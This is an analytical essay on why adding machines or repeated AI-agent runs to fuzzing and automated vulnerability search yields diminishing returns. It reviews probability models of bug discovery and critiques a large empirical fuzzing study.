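# Diminishing Returns from Parallel Fuzzing and Automated Vulnerability Search

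## How automated bug search works and what adding computers can mean

Automated vulnerability search uses computer programs to find security flaws in other programs. Its most established method is fuzzing, in which one program feeds another large numbers of generated inputs and monitors it for crashes or other faults. A newer method uses AI systems that read source code and test their own guesses about flaws. Both methods can run on as many computers as someone is willing to pay for. Returns diminish when each added computer finds fewer new flaws than the one before it.

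A bug is any mistake that makes a program do something its developers did not intend. For example, the image parser in a web browser turns the bytes of a picture file into pixels. If it draws a blue sky in green, that is a bug, but probably not a dangerous one. If a specially built file makes it write data past the end of the memory reserved for the picture, whoever built the file may be able to crash the browser or take control of it. A bug that an attacker could use in this way is a vulnerability. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the handling of vulnerability reports, defines the term more broadly, as any conditions or behaviours that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy", which includes bad configuration as well as bad code. An exploit is an input or program that uses a vulnerability to achieve some effect. CERT/CC notes that sometimes the effect is only to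 demonstrate that the flaw exists.

A search that produces a hundred crashes may have found fewer than a hundred vulnerabilities, because many crashes can come from one bug and some bugs are useless to an attacker.

### Fuzzing an image parser

*The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) describes a loop that nearly all fuzzers share. The fuzzer picks a starting point, generates an input from it, runs the target program on that input, checks whether anything went wrong, updates its records and repeats. In the simplest version, a black-box fuzzer, the records hardly matter. The fuzzer writes a file of random bytes, passes it to an image parser, checks whether the parser crashes, and repeats.

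Testing an image parser with random files mostly wastes time. A JPEG file has to begin with two particular byte values, and the parser immediately rejects anything else. Almost every random file fails this check, so the complicated code deeper in the parser, where the interesting bugs are likely to be, rarely runs.

The usual remedy is to measure coverage, meaning how much of the target's code the inputs tried so far have executed. Shirai, Nourry and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing*, reproduce a coverage report for one open-source project in which the inputs had executed 2,335 of 3,046 lines, about 77%. To collect such figures during a run, the compiler adds small markers throughout the target program that record which parts ran. A greybox fuzzer uses the record as feedback: it keeps any input that reaches new code and mutates it further, by flipping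 bits, overwriting bytes or splicing two files together. The stored inputs from which it makes new ones are its seed corpus. (The name "greybox" places it between black-box fuzzers, which see only what goes in and what comes out, and white-box fuzzers, which analyse the program's internal logic and are much slower per input.)

In *Pulling JPEGs out of thin air* (2014), Michał Zalewski described running AFL, the greybox fuzzer he wrote, on a JPEG parser. He gave AFL no information about the JPEG format and only one seed, a text file containing the word "hello". Within about a millisecond, AFL had tried changing the first byte to the value a JPEG requires. The parser still rejected the file but took a slightly different path through its code, so AFL kept the file as a seed. Mutating that seed soon produced the correct second byte, and the parser now reported that the file ended too early. Later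 mutations added more of the format's structural elements one by one. After about six hours on an eight-core machine, AFL produced its first valid picture, a blank grey strip 3 pixels wide and 784 tall.

A toy example shows how large the saving is. In a talk for It Will Never Work in Theory, the fuzzing researcher Marcel Böhme considers a program that crashes only on the four characters "bad!" and checks them one at a time. Each character can take 256 values, so a black-box fuzzer needs about 256⁴ inputs on average, or 4.3 billion. A greybox fuzzer that changes one randomly chosen character to a random value has a 1 in 4 × 256 = 1,024 chance of getting the next character right, provided it has picked the most advanced seed. The corpus gains one seed at each success, which makes that pick a little less likely each time. The expected total is

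1,024 + 2,048 + 3,072 + 4,096 = 10,240 inputs.

This works because the program checks its input in small steps, and each step shows up in the coverage record. When a program checks many bytes at once, the record doesn't show partial matches. A PNG image, for example, begins with an eight-byte signature, which *PrescientFuzz* (2024) gives as the first obstacle for a fuzzer that starts without a valid PNG file. If the parser compares all eight bytes in one operation, seven correct bytes produce the same coverage as none, so the fuzzer must guess among 256⁸ possibilities.

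People get round this by supplying good seeds. The manual for LLVM's *libFuzzer*, another widely used greybox fuzzer, suggests a varied collection of small image files for a graphics library. Isosceles' *How to Build a Fuzzing Corpus* describes the common rule of choosing the smallest set of files that together cover the most branches in the target's code.

An image parser is usually a library, a collection of functions for other programs to call, so the fuzzer cannot run it directly on a file. Somebody has to write a harness, a short piece of code that takes raw bytes from the fuzzer, puts them into the form the library expects and calls the function under test. The harness determines which code the fuzzer can reach. *Orion* (2025) warns that a bad harness may misuse the library and cause spurious crashes that hide the real ones.

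The other piece is a sanitizer, a set of checks that the compiler builds into the target to expose silent errors. A parser that writes one byte past the end of its buffer will often keep running, and a fuzzer that detects only crashes will miss the error. LLVM's *AddressSanitizer* catches such writes, along with uses of memory that the program has already released. It typically halves the target's speed. Most people who fuzz C and C++ code accept the slowdown because an error helps the search only if it is detected.

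### How an AI agent searches

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools such as a file browser, a debugger and a command line. The model writes a command, software carries it out, and the output goes back to the model as text. Models handle text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Developers charge by the token, so the natural measure of effort is the token budget, the number of tokens a model may read and write in one attempt at a task.

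Google Project Zero (2024), Google's team of vulnerability researchers, published the trace of one successful search. The agent, Big Sleep, was searching SQLite, a widely used database engine. Its prompt contained a recent change to the SQLite code and a request to look for related flaws that the change had left unfixed. The model read the change and wrote that the most likely problem was in how SQLite handles search conditions on virtual tables, which are tables whose contents the program computes on demand. After reading more code, it adapted an existing test and ran it. The test failed because it needed an extension missing from that copy of SQLite. The agent then searched the source for virtual tables that were present, chose `generate_series`, which produces lists of numbers, and wrote a query for it.

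The program crashed because one function treated −1, the number SQLite uses to label a table's row identifier, as an ordinary column number and wrote to memory in front of a short array. The agent had set out to find a slightly different bug, which Project Zero remarks often happens to human researchers too.

The agent ran far fewer inputs than a fuzzer would and used far more computation on each. It also depended less on what a harness included. Google's fuzzing service had been testing SQLite for years, but its harness was built without `generate_series`. An alternative harness had an older version of the faulty function, from before the bug was introduced. More machine time on either harness could not have found the bug, because neither contained the faulty code.

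In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe how they organised many agents to search for bugs at the AI company Anthropic. Each copy of the model gets a sealed-off environment containing the program and its source code, with a one-paragraph prompt that amounts to a request to find a vulnerability. It reads the code, looks for a possible flaw, runs the program to check, and produces either a bug report with a working demonstration or a statement that there is no bug. To stop hundreds of copies from reporting the same flaw, the team assigns each a different file. The model first scores every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain something interesting, and the copies start with the highest-scoring files. A final agent judges whether each reported bug is real and worth attention.

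### Four ways of adding effort

"Scaling up" a search can mean several different things, and evidence about one of them may say little about another.

The simplest way to use more computing is to run the search for longer. A greybox fuzzer builds on its own corpus, so each hour starts from what the earlier hours found. Shirai and colleagues cite industry advice that a fuzzing campaign on a fixed version of a program should last at least a week and ideally thirty days. They contrast this with OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for open-source projects, which by default fuzzes each project for around ten minutes a day, indefinitely. The two are hard to compare because developers keep changing the code between the daily sessions, and some of the changes introduce new bugs. For an AI agent, running longer means a larger token budget for a single attempt.

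Someone in a hurry can instead put more machines on one target. Ten machines for an hour cost the same as one machine for ten hours. For a black-box fuzzer, the results are also equivalent, since no input depends on an earlier one. Böhme's computer needs 6.3 seconds to generate the four billion inputs for the toy program, and a hundred such computers would need 63 milliseconds. They would find the same bug a hundred times sooner, not a hundred times as many bugs. With greybox fuzzers, the machines also need to share the useful inputs they find. LibFuzzer does this through a common corpus directory, which lets each process use inputs found by the others. Without sharing, each machine will spend its first hours rediscovering the same easy paths.

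Running the same AI agent again is different from both. Each run starts with no memory of the last and takes a different course because language models choose their words partly at random. A given bug therefore has a per-run probability, the chance that one run of that agent finds it. The buyer of many runs gets their union, which is every distinct finding that at least one run reported. Ten one-million-token runs cost roughly as much as one ten-million-token run. The long run can build on its earlier work, while the short ones can try ten different approaches, and it's hard to tell in advance which will find more. Fuzzing researchers also repeat runs, though mostly for measurement. Google's *Glossary* for its fuzzer-testing service calls one run of one fuzzer on one target a trial, and gives the example of comparing two fuzzers by running twenty trials of each.

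Finally, the extra effort can go to more targets. A program that nobody has searched before has its own bugs, so the total found may keep rising roughly in proportion to spending as long as unsearched programs of similar quality remain. Some approaches fall between searching one target harder and searching several. Carlini and colleagues point each agent at a different file, and LLVM's documentation recommends splitting a harness that accepts several file formats into one harness per format.

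### Three shapes of the discovery curve

A discovery curve plots the number of distinct bugs found against effort. The table shows three shapes the curve might take in a hypothetical case where the first unit of effort finds 10 bugs and the effort then doubles five times.

| Effort | Linear | Power-law (× 1.4 per doubling) | Logarithmic (+ 10 per doubling) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
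| 2 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 4 | 40 | 20 | 30 |
| 8 | 80 | 27 | 40 |
| 16 | 160 | 38 | 50 |
| 32 | 320 | 54 | 60 |

On the linear curve, doubling the effort doubles the number of bugs found. On the power-law curve, each doubling of effort multiplies the total by the same factor, which is below two. If that factor is 1.4, the total grows roughly with the square root of the effort, so finding twice as many bugs takes about four times the effort. On the logarithmic curve, each doubling of effort adds the same number of bugs.

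"Exponential cost" describes the same logarithmic curve, but in terms of the effort needed to find a given number of bugs. If finding 10 more bugs always takes double the effort, then finding 20 more takes four times the effort, 50 more takes 32 times and 100 more takes 1,024 times. Böhme reports this pattern for fuzzers when the number of machines grows and the time allowed stays the same.

In the last row of the table, the power-law total is still below the logarithmic one. After one more doubling it is ahead, with 75 bugs against 70, and at 1,024 units the power-law curve reaches about 290 bugs, the logarithmic curve about 110 and the linear curve 10,240. An experiment that covers only a few doublings can therefore be a poor guide to what happens at a thousand times the effort, a scale that anyone with enough computers can easily reach by copying the search software.

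Suppose each unit of effort in the table is one copy of an AI agent. On the linear curve, the thousandth copy finds 10 new bugs, just as the first did. On the power-law curve, it adds about a seventh of a bug, so finding one more bug takes about seven more copies. On the logarithmic curve, it takes closer to seventy. The question for both fuzzers and AI agents is which curve is closest to the truth.

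## Why new bugs become harder to find: the probability models

The curve a search follows depends on its chance of hitting each bug, and above all on how much those chances differ between bugs. Fairly simple probability theory shows why returns diminish in every case, and why they can diminish slowly or sharply.

### Testing as the discovery of species

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) compares fuzzing to an ecologist's survey of the insect species in a rain forest. The ecologist catches insects and sorts them by species. Common species turn up immediately and rare ones slowly, and some are still missing when the money runs out. In fuzzing, each generated input is a caught insect, and what it makes the program do is its species. A species can be a path through the code, a covered line or a bug, depending on what the tester wants to count. Ecologists have spent some three decades developing ways to estimate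 what a sample has missed, and Böhme proposed that software testers use them.

Let pᵢ be the probability that a single input triggers bug i. One input misses the bug with probability 1 − pᵢ, and n inputs all miss it with probability (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. The chance that at least one of them hits it is therefore 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. Adding these chances over all the bugs gives the expected number of different bugs found after n inputs:

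S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

The formula depends only on the number of inputs, so it gives the same result whether those inputs come from more machines or a longer search. This assumes that coordinating the machines doesn't reduce their efficiency.

The formula also assumes that each pᵢ stays fixed, which is true of a black-box fuzzer but not of a greybox one, whose growing corpus makes deeper bugs easier to hit. Böhme saw this effect when he ran AFL on libjpeg-turbo, an image library used in many browsers, and used the early results to predict later coverage. At ten minutes, he predicted that AFL would have executed 71.7% of the program's statements by minute fifteen. It had executed 83.3%, because it had broken through to new code. The predictions were good once such breakthroughs had become rare. At ten hours, he predicted 96.9% coverage for hour twenty, and AFL reached 97.1%.

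pᵢ depends as much on the searcher as on the bug. *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve*, a two-part derivation by a Microsoft data scientist, gives the example of a sophisticated fuzzer that has run for millions of inputs and seems to have exhausted a product. A new fuzzer made of five lines of Python then finds many more bugs. AI agents also have blind spots. Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) found in *PROBE* that runs of one model overlapped with each other about six times more than with the bugs that human maintainers fixed. A discovery curve therefore describes one searcher on one target, and it can flatten while bugs remain in the target.

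### The curve for a single bug

If one input in a million triggers a bug, the chance of having found it is about 1% after 10,000 inputs and about 2% after 20,000. As long as the chance is small, it grows almost in proportion to the number of inputs. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, compare this to a lottery, where two tickets give twice the chance of winning that one does.

The chance of finding a bug stops growing in proportion to the number of inputs once some inputs hit a bug that an earlier input has already hit. In Böhme and Falk's other example, rolling six dice gives only about four times the chance of at least one six that rolling a single die gives, because some rolls contain two or more sixes when one is enough. The chance of finding the one-in-a-million bug is 63% after a million inputs, 86% after two million and 95% after three million.

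When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is very close to e⁻ⁿᵖ, so the chance of success depends only on np, the number of hits to expect. At np = 1 it equals 1 − 1/e, which is the 63% above. This point has a special role if the chance is plotted against doublings of effort, as Böhme and Falk do. The slope of that plot is proportional to np·e⁻ⁿᵖ, which rises until np = 1 and falls afterwards, so the curve is S-shaped and 1 − 1/e marks its inflection point. (Plotted against plain effort, the same curve has no inflection. It bends downwards from the start.)

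A bug's chance of being found rises from 5% to 95% over about six doublings of n. The bugs in a large program can differ in probability by a factor of billions, which is thirty doublings or more. On that scale, each bug goes from almost certainly missed to almost certainly found in a fairly narrow window around n = 1/p.

### Three ways to spread the probabilities

As a rule of thumb, after n inputs the search has found most of the bugs with probabilities above 1/n and few of those below. Doubling the number of inputs lowers this threshold to 1/(2n), and the newly found bugs are roughly those with probabilities between the two values. The shape of the discovery curve therefore depends on how many bugs there are in each factor-of-two band of probability.

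Suppose first that a program has 1,000 bugs and that each input has a one-in-a-million chance of triggering any given bug. The first find takes about 1,000 inputs. When half the bugs are known, half of all hits are repeats, so the next find takes about 2,000. The last one takes about a million. Returns diminish because more and more hits are repeats, just as the final cards of a collectible set are hard to get even when the manufacturer prints equal numbers of each. But the search still finishes quickly, with about 632 bugs found after a million inputs, 950 after three million and 999 after seven million. While the number of inputs n is far below 1/p, where p is the probability of triggering a given bug, doubling n nearly doubles the finds. A few doublings later, almost every bug has been found.

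If the 1,000 bugs are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, every factor-of-two band has the same number. Böhme and Falk's simulation spreads them over 32 doublings, a range of about four billion to one, so each band holds 1,000 ÷ 32, or about 31 bugs. Each doubling of effort then finds about 31 more. These logarithmic returns last until the search reaches the end of the range, which would take billions of times the original effort.

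The third possibility is a heavier tail, meaning that each band of rarer bugs holds more bugs than the band before it. If the number of bugs with a probability above x grows as 1/xˢ as x shrinks, for some s between 0 and 1, then the number found after n inputs grows as nˢ. For example, s is 0.5 if the r-th most likely bug is 1/r² as likely as the first, so that the second is a quarter as likely and the third a ninth. The number of bugs found then doubles each time the number of inputs quadruples. If one input in a thousand triggers the first bug, the formula gives about 56 bugs after a million inputs, 112 after four million and 224 after sixteen million.

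The heavy-tailed program is in one sense the worst of the three, because it has more rare bugs than any realistic search will find. Those same bugs keep returns higher for anyone who continues searching.

### What "power law" and "exponential" mean here

Böhme and Falk say that their simulated bugs follow a power law and that the second most likely bug is half as likely as the first, "and so on", but these descriptions give different distributions. If each bug is half as likely as the one before, the hundredth is 2⁹⁹ (about 6 × 10²⁹) times less likely than the first. Under the 1/r² power law, it is only 10,000 times less likely.

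The "half as likely" description doesn't quite fit the simulation either. It would be about right for 32 bugs spread over 32 doublings, but with 1,000 bugs in the same range, neighbours in the ranking differ in probability by only about 2%. The decline is still geometric, because each step down the ranking divides the probability by roughly the same factor. Calling a log-even spread a power law is defensible, since the number of bugs per unit of probability is proportional to 1/p, which is a power of p. But it is the borderline case where s is zero, whereas a true power law over ranks has s above zero and gives power-law returns.

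The effort needed to find more bugs grows exponentially under the log-even model but not under the 1/r² power law. In the log-even example with 31 bugs per doubling, each bug takes a fixed multiple of the effort needed for the last, so going from 500 known bugs to 1,000 takes 16 more doublings, or 65,536 times the effort. Under the power law, the same increase takes four times the effort, and the thousandth bug takes about twice as much effort as the five-hundredth.

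However, the multiple can be small. If each doubling of effort finds 31 bugs, each new bug raises the total effort by only 2.2%, whereas at one bug per doubling, each new bug takes as much effort as all the previous ones combined. Fuzzing a program with many bugs at every level of difficulty may therefore look worthwhile for a long time, even though the returns are strictly logarithmic.

Böhme and Falk infer the distribution in real programs from their measured curves, which look like straight lines when plotted against doublings of effort, as the log-even simulation does. But a mild power law also looks nearly straight over a short range. With s = 0.2, each doubling multiplies the total by 1.15, and a straight line fitted to the exact values over five doublings explains 99% of the variation. Over twenty doublings, about a million times the original effort, the power law gives 16 times the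 original number of bugs, while the straight line gives about five times. A good straight-line fit over a few doublings is therefore decent evidence that returns are poor, but weak evidence that they are logarithmic.

### The k/t law of software reliability

Engineers studying the reliability of large systems encountered the log-even distribution long before fuzzing became common. In the 1980s, Adams reviewed the bug history of IBM's mainframe operating systems and found that the failure rate fell much more slowly than the standard theory of a single bug predicted. After t hours of testing and fixing, the software failed at a rate of about k/t, where k is a constant for that system. Getting a system to run for 10,000 hours between failures takes at least about 10,000 hours of testing.

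In *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species* (1999), Brady, Anderson and Ball set out to explain why new bugs become harder to find. Anderson gives the plainest account of the idea in a later paper, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*. He imagines a tester who, after ten minutes, finds a bug that causes a failure about every ten minutes. After half an hour, the tester gets lucky and finds one that causes a failure every 42 minutes. After a million hours, most bugs that cause failures more often than once in a million hours should be gone.

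A bug that causes failures at rate ε survives t hours of testing with probability e⁻ᵋᵗ, so on average it still contributes ε·e⁻ᵋᵗ to the failure rate. This contribution is largest when ε = 1/t. At any moment, most failures come from bugs with rates near 1/t, because bugs with much higher rates are already fixed and those with much lower rates rarely cause failures. If the bugs are spread evenly on a log scale, the number with rates near 1/t stays about the same as t grows, and their contributions add up to k/t, where k is a constant.

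Each failure reveals a bug, which is then fixed, so k/t is also the rate at which the tester finds new bugs. Integrating this rate over time gives a total that grows as k·log t, the logarithmic discovery curve again. Each time the testing time doubles, the tester finds about 0.69k more bugs.

Anderson infers from this that if access to the source code made every bug five times easier to find, testers would still find new bugs at the same rate, k/t, after a long period of testing, because the factor of five cancels out. They would have found more bugs by any given date, because they would be further along the curve. In the log-even case, a faster searcher makes a one-off gain of a fixed number of bugs.

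The k/t law seems less general than Brady and colleagues claim. Using an analogy with the physics of heat, they argue that it should hold for nearly any large system over a wide range of testing times. But they ignore slow drifts in k, which are exactly what would separate a logarithmic curve from a mild power law. The data they cite also fit the law only in part. Measurements across many commercial products found that the number of bugs per unit of failure rate ε followed roughly 1/ε for the rarer bugs, as the law requires, but 1/ε¹·⁵ for the more frequent ones, which is the heavy tail with s = 0.5.

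If a fuzzer's bugs had the same pattern, the number found would grow with the square root of the effort at first and logarithmically later. Projecting from the early results would therefore overestimate how many bugs further effort would find.

### Discovery rates that decay as a power of time

A more recent model describes the overall rate of discovery rather than individual bugs. Lohn and Jackson (2022) use it in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* to study how AI might change the balance between attackers and defenders. They assume that a searcher finds new vulnerabilities at a rate of C/tᵅ, where C is roughly the initial rate and α measures how quickly discoveries slow down. They interpret a small α as a sign of a "creative" searcher, one that finds new kinds of vulnerability after the easy ones are gone.

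The k/t law is the case α = 1, and the other curves correspond to other values:

| α | Discovery rate after effort doubles | Total found |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | linear |
| 0.5 | falls to 71% | grows as the square root of effort |
| 1 | falls to 50% | logarithmic |
| 2 | falls to 25% | levels off |

For bug bounty programmes, in which companies pay outsiders who report vulnerabilities, Lohn and Jackson use an α of about 0.4. The total then grows as t⁰·⁶, so doubling the time gives about 1.5 times as many vulnerabilities. For simple black-box fuzzers they use values from 2 to 4. At these values, a fuzzer in the model finds practically nothing new after a few months, while the human crowd is still finding vulnerabilities ten years later. They conclude that using more computing to shorten a long search is worth the money only while the searcher remains creative enough.

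The fuzzer part of this comparison seems to rest on a confusion between two exponents. In the fuzzing data behind the range of 2 to 4, α describes how fast a bug's probability falls with its rank r, counting from the likeliest bug, not how fast discoveries slow over time. If probabilities fall as 1/r², finds grow as n⁰·⁵ and the discovery rate decays with an exponent of 0.5. If they fall as 1/r⁴, finds grow as n⁰·²⁵ and the rate decays with an exponent of 0.75. Both decay exponents are below 1, so the fuzzer would slow down without ever levelling off. It would still fall behind the human crowd in the long run, but by much less than the model suggests.

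The contrast between speed and creativity doesn't depend on this. Lohn and Jackson compare two imagined AI systems, one that works ten times faster than the human crowd and one that works at human speed with an α ten times smaller. Ten times as many attempts multiply the crowd's total by 10⁰·⁶, or about four, however long the search goes on. The more creative system starts without that advantage, but its rate of discovery hardly falls. On these equations, its total would overtake the faster system's after a little over three years. Running ten copies of an existing searcher is, at best, equivalent to making it ten times faster.

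### Estimating what the next input will find

All of these models need probabilities that the tester doesn't have. The tester can still estimate the chance that the next input will find something new with the Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published and credited to Alan Turing. It is the number of species seen exactly once, called singletons, divided by the number of inputs so far.

This works because the singletons, each the only input of its species in the sample, are exactly the inputs that would have been new to someone who had seen all the others. Their share of the sample is therefore a reasonable guess at the probability that the next input will be new.

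Böhme's run of AFL on libjpeg-turbo illustrates the estimate, with paths through the code as the species. After 12 hours, AFL had tried 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths had turned up exactly once. The estimated chance that the next input would find a new path was 447 ÷ 63.6 million, or about seven in a million, so the expected wait for a new path was about a minute and a half. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had turned up exactly once, and the expected wait had grown to 15 minutes. AFL's display could have misled its user into thinking that discovery was speeding up, because it shows the time since the last new path, which happened to be 18 minutes at the first check and 31 seconds at the second.

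The estimate can also help identify which curve a search follows. Doubling the effort should halve the chance of a find under the k/t law, and reduce it by a factor of 1.4 under a power law with s = 0.5. In this run the effort roughly doubled and the chance fell by a factor of nine, which means AFL was running out of paths it could reach. After a week it had found 5,392 paths and no crashes.

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, stress that the estimate errs on the safe side. It is too high on average, because some singletons are fairly common species that happened to appear only once. In their simulation of 20 equally common bugs and 25 observations, the average estimate was 29.3% and the true figure 27.7%. They also point out that the estimate's meaning depends on who does the sampling. For a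 fuzzer, it is the chance that the next machine-made input finds something new, which is a poor guide to the chance that a user, or an attacker with a different tool, will run into a bug.

Estimating how many species remain is much harder than estimating whether the next input will find one. Böhme uses a formula from ecology that estimates the number of undiscovered species as f₁² ÷ (2f₂), where f₁ is the number of species seen once and f₂ the number seen twice. After one day of fuzzing libjpeg-turbo, the formula gave 95² ÷ (2 × 42), or about 107 undiscovered paths, but AFL found about 300 more in the following six days.

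Microsoft explains why this kind of error may be unavoidable. If a program has 100 bugs that are each triggered by one input in a thousand, and another 100 that are each triggered by one in a billion, the fuzzer finds practically all of the first hundred within 10,000 inputs. The discovery curve then stays flat until the first of the rarer bugs appears, at about ten million inputs. Until then, nothing in the data indicates that half the bugs remain. So nobody can extrapolate a discovery curve very far, by any method, without assuming something about the rare bugs they haven't seen.

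### Two models for repeated runs

Researchers who run the same AI agent many times have the same counting problem, with a run in place of an input and the per-run probability in place of pᵢ. They fit their results with two existing models that differ mainly in their assumptions about rare bugs.

The beta-binomial model assumes that the agent can find a fixed number of bugs, each with its own probability of being found in a given run. These probabilities follow a beta distribution, which has two adjustable parameters and can put most bugs near 0, most near 1, or many at both ends. For each bug, the number of runs that find it follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of tosses of a biased coin.

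Suppose a run has, on average, a 10% chance of finding a given bug. If every bug had that same probability, 81 runs would miss only about one bug in 5,000. If the probabilities instead followed a typical beta distribution with the same average (parameters 1 and 9), the chance that n runs all miss a bug would be 9 ÷ (9 + n), so 81 runs would miss one bug in ten. More bugs are missed because the spread in probabilities includes a group of bugs that hardly any run finds. The total number of bugs found still levels off eventually, because the model has a fixed number of bugs.

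The stable-beta model, also called the three-parameter beta process, does not assume a fixed number of bugs. *Beta processes, stick-breaking, and power laws* (Broderick, Jordan and Pitman, 2011) describes how a beta process produces an infinite collection of probabilities, and how each observation turns every one of them into a yes or a no. Almost all the probabilities are so tiny that any single run still reports a finite number of bugs. Masoero, Camerlenghi and colleagues (2019) used the model in *More for less* to predict how many new genetic variants researchers would find by sequencing more genomes. The number of possible variants is finite, but it is so far beyond what any study will reach that Masoero and colleagues found it easier to leave the limit out.

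The model has three parameters. The mass is the expected number of bugs from the first run. The concentration adjusts how common the more widespread bugs are. The discount, σ, sets how heavy the tail of rare bugs is and matters most for large numbers of runs. Masoero and colleagues prove that when σ is above zero, the number of new bugs found grows as the number of further runs raised to the power σ, so σ plays the same role as s above. When σ is zero, the growth is logarithmic.

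For example, suppose the first run finds 10 bugs and the concentration is 1. With σ = 0, run n finds 10/n new bugs on average, which is the k/t law with time measured in runs. The hundredth run then finds an average of 0.1 new bugs. With σ = 0.5, it finds about 1.1, eleven times as many.

Both models assume that no run uses what another run has found. Masoero and colleagues also assume that each variant appears independently of the others, although they know that neighbouring positions in a genome are often linked. Bugs are probably linked too, since an agent that reads a file carefully may find several in it at once. Extrapolation is a larger risk, because both models may fit a handful of runs about equally well. The forecast for a thousand runs then depends mostly on the choice of model, since the beta-binomial curve has to level off while the stable-beta curve keeps rising.

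## The fuzzing study that found exponential costs

The models don't determine which curve real fuzzers follow, so Böhme and Falk turned to data. They ran two greybox fuzzers on almost three hundred open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time, and concluded that each doubling of the number of machines yields roughly the same number of new bugs. They call this an empirical law, like Moore's law, meaning a pattern in observations that holds only as long as bug probabilities are spread out in the right way.

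### Programs, runs and measurements

The largest group of programs came from OSS-Fuzz, which contained 1,326 at the time. Böhme and Falk kept 263 of these, totalling 58.3 million lines of code. They left out programs that ran fewer than 1,000 inputs per second, and programs that crashed or stopped yielding new coverage within the first few minutes. They also took 25 programs from Google's Fuzzer Test Suite, each with at least one known vulnerability. They used LibFuzzer on both groups and AFL on six large programs, including the video library ffmpeg and the network analyser Wireshark.

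| Programs | Fuzzer | Length of a run | Runs per program | Processor time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 263 from OSS-Fuzz | LibFuzzer | 6 hours | 4 | 263 days |
| 25 from the Fuzzer Test Suite | LibFuzzer | 6 hours | 20 | 125 days |
| 5 large programs | AFL | 4 days | 10 | 200 days |
| libxml2, an XML parser | AFL | 90 days | 10 | 900 days |

Elsewhere the paper gives the length of the shorter AFL runs as seven days, which would bring the total to about four and a half years. Most of the processor time went to one program, libxml2, while nearly all the others got six hours per run.

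The bug counts come only from LibFuzzer, which by default ends a run at the first crash. On OSS-Fuzz, the researchers counted how many runs had crashed by a given time. On the test suite, they treated the first crash as the discovery of the known vulnerability. For AFL, they measured progress by the number of seeds in the corpus and the share of AFL's coverage map that the inputs had filled. They tracked coverage for LibFuzzer too, both as branches and as "features", which also reflect how often an input runs each branch.

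### How one machine became a thousand

Each run used one processor core. Böhme and Falk calculated what 2ˣ machines would have found by dividing every time stamp by 2ˣ and changing nothing else. If LibFuzzer crashed a program after 40 minutes, they counted this as a crash after five minutes on eight machines. A six-hour run could therefore represent eight machines working for 45 minutes, or about a thousand working for 20 seconds.

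This treats eight machines as one machine running eight times as fast. The two are equivalent for a black-box fuzzer, but a greybox fuzzer builds each seed on earlier ones. In Böhme's toy program that crashes on "bad!", a greybox fuzzer needs about 10,240 inputs. Dividing the time by the number of machines would imply that 10,240 machines could find the crash in the time it takes to run one input. Real machines would need at least four rounds, because none of them can build on the correct second letter until some machine has found it.

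The rescaling also assumes that every new seed reaches every other machine instantly and without overhead, so Böhme and Falk describe their results as optimistic. However, *UltraFuzz* (2020) presents a distributed fuzzing system that achieved faster-than-proportional speed-ups on real machines, and says these "might threaten" the law.

The study measured how discoveries accumulate over time on one machine. Each time the running time doubled, the fuzzer found about the same number of new things.

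### The three laws

The first law is that the number of new bugs grows at most in proportion to the number of times the machine count doubles. On OSS-Fuzz, with a 45-minute window and one to eight simulated machines, a straight line against doublings explained 98.8% of the variation (R²) in the number of crashed runs, 99.9% in features and 99.6% in branches.

On the test suite, the R² for vulnerabilities was 98.6% with a one-minute window and up to 256 machines, and 97.3% with an eight-minute window and up to 32 machines. Each doubling of the number of machines yielded roughly one more vulnerability. At that rate, someone who starts with 25,000 machines needs 25.6 million to find ten more vulnerabilities and 26 billion to find twenty more.

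On OSS-Fuzz, each doubling of machines led to crashes in roughly 25 to 30 more programs, so one more crash took only 2% or 3% more machines, a much smaller increase than in the other collection. Both curves are logarithmic. They differ mainly because OSS-Fuzz had 263 programs and the other collection had 25, so each doubling on OSS-Fuzz was applied to more programs where a bug could be found.

According to the second law, twice as many machines find the same bugs in half the time. Böhme and Falk describe this as "exponentially" more machines finding them "exponentially" faster. With 512 machines, the time to crash 166 OSS-Fuzz runs fell from five hours and 55 minutes to under a minute.

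That result follows from the method. The researchers divided five hours and 55 minutes (21,300 seconds) by 512 to get about 42 seconds, so no outcome of the experiment could have contradicted the law. The law is a sensible assumption about ideal machines, but the study doesn't test it.

The third law describes the chance of finding one particular bug. For a window of 20 seconds, the researchers estimated it as the share of the 20 runs that had found the bug. LibFuzzer found the vulnerability in c-ares, a library for looking up internet addresses, in all 20 runs on a single machine. It never found the ones in harfbuzz and lcms. For most of the others shown, the chance stayed near zero, rose over several doublings and then levelled off near one, much like the S-shaped curve from probability theory. The researchers saw similar shapes for LibFuzzer's chance of reaching half the features it normally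 covers in six hours.

This is weaker support for the theory than it looks. With rescaled time, the plotted chance is the share of runs that have succeeded so far. That share can only rise, from zero to one if every run eventually succeeds, and its curve will look roughly S-shaped on this kind of plot for almost any bug whose discovery time varies from run to run.

### Programs that did not fit

The AFL results are less consistent. Only three of the six programs showed the expected straight line for seeds, with an R² above 97%. On the other three, each doubling brought fewer new seeds than the one before, so the returns were worse than logarithmic. Map coverage mostly behaved the same way. On Wireshark, 64 machines reached no more map coverage in 45 minutes than eight. In real time, AFL's map coverage did not increase between the sixth hour and the forty-eighth.

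libxml2 departed from the law in the other direction. Its coverage began to rise faster than the earlier data suggested, which is why Böhme and Falk continued those runs for three months. They found two phases, each a nearly perfect straight line with an R² above 99%, and the second steeper than the first. A plausible explanation is that AFL got past some obstacle and reached a new part of the code, as it had done with libjpeg-turbo in Böhme's earlier work.

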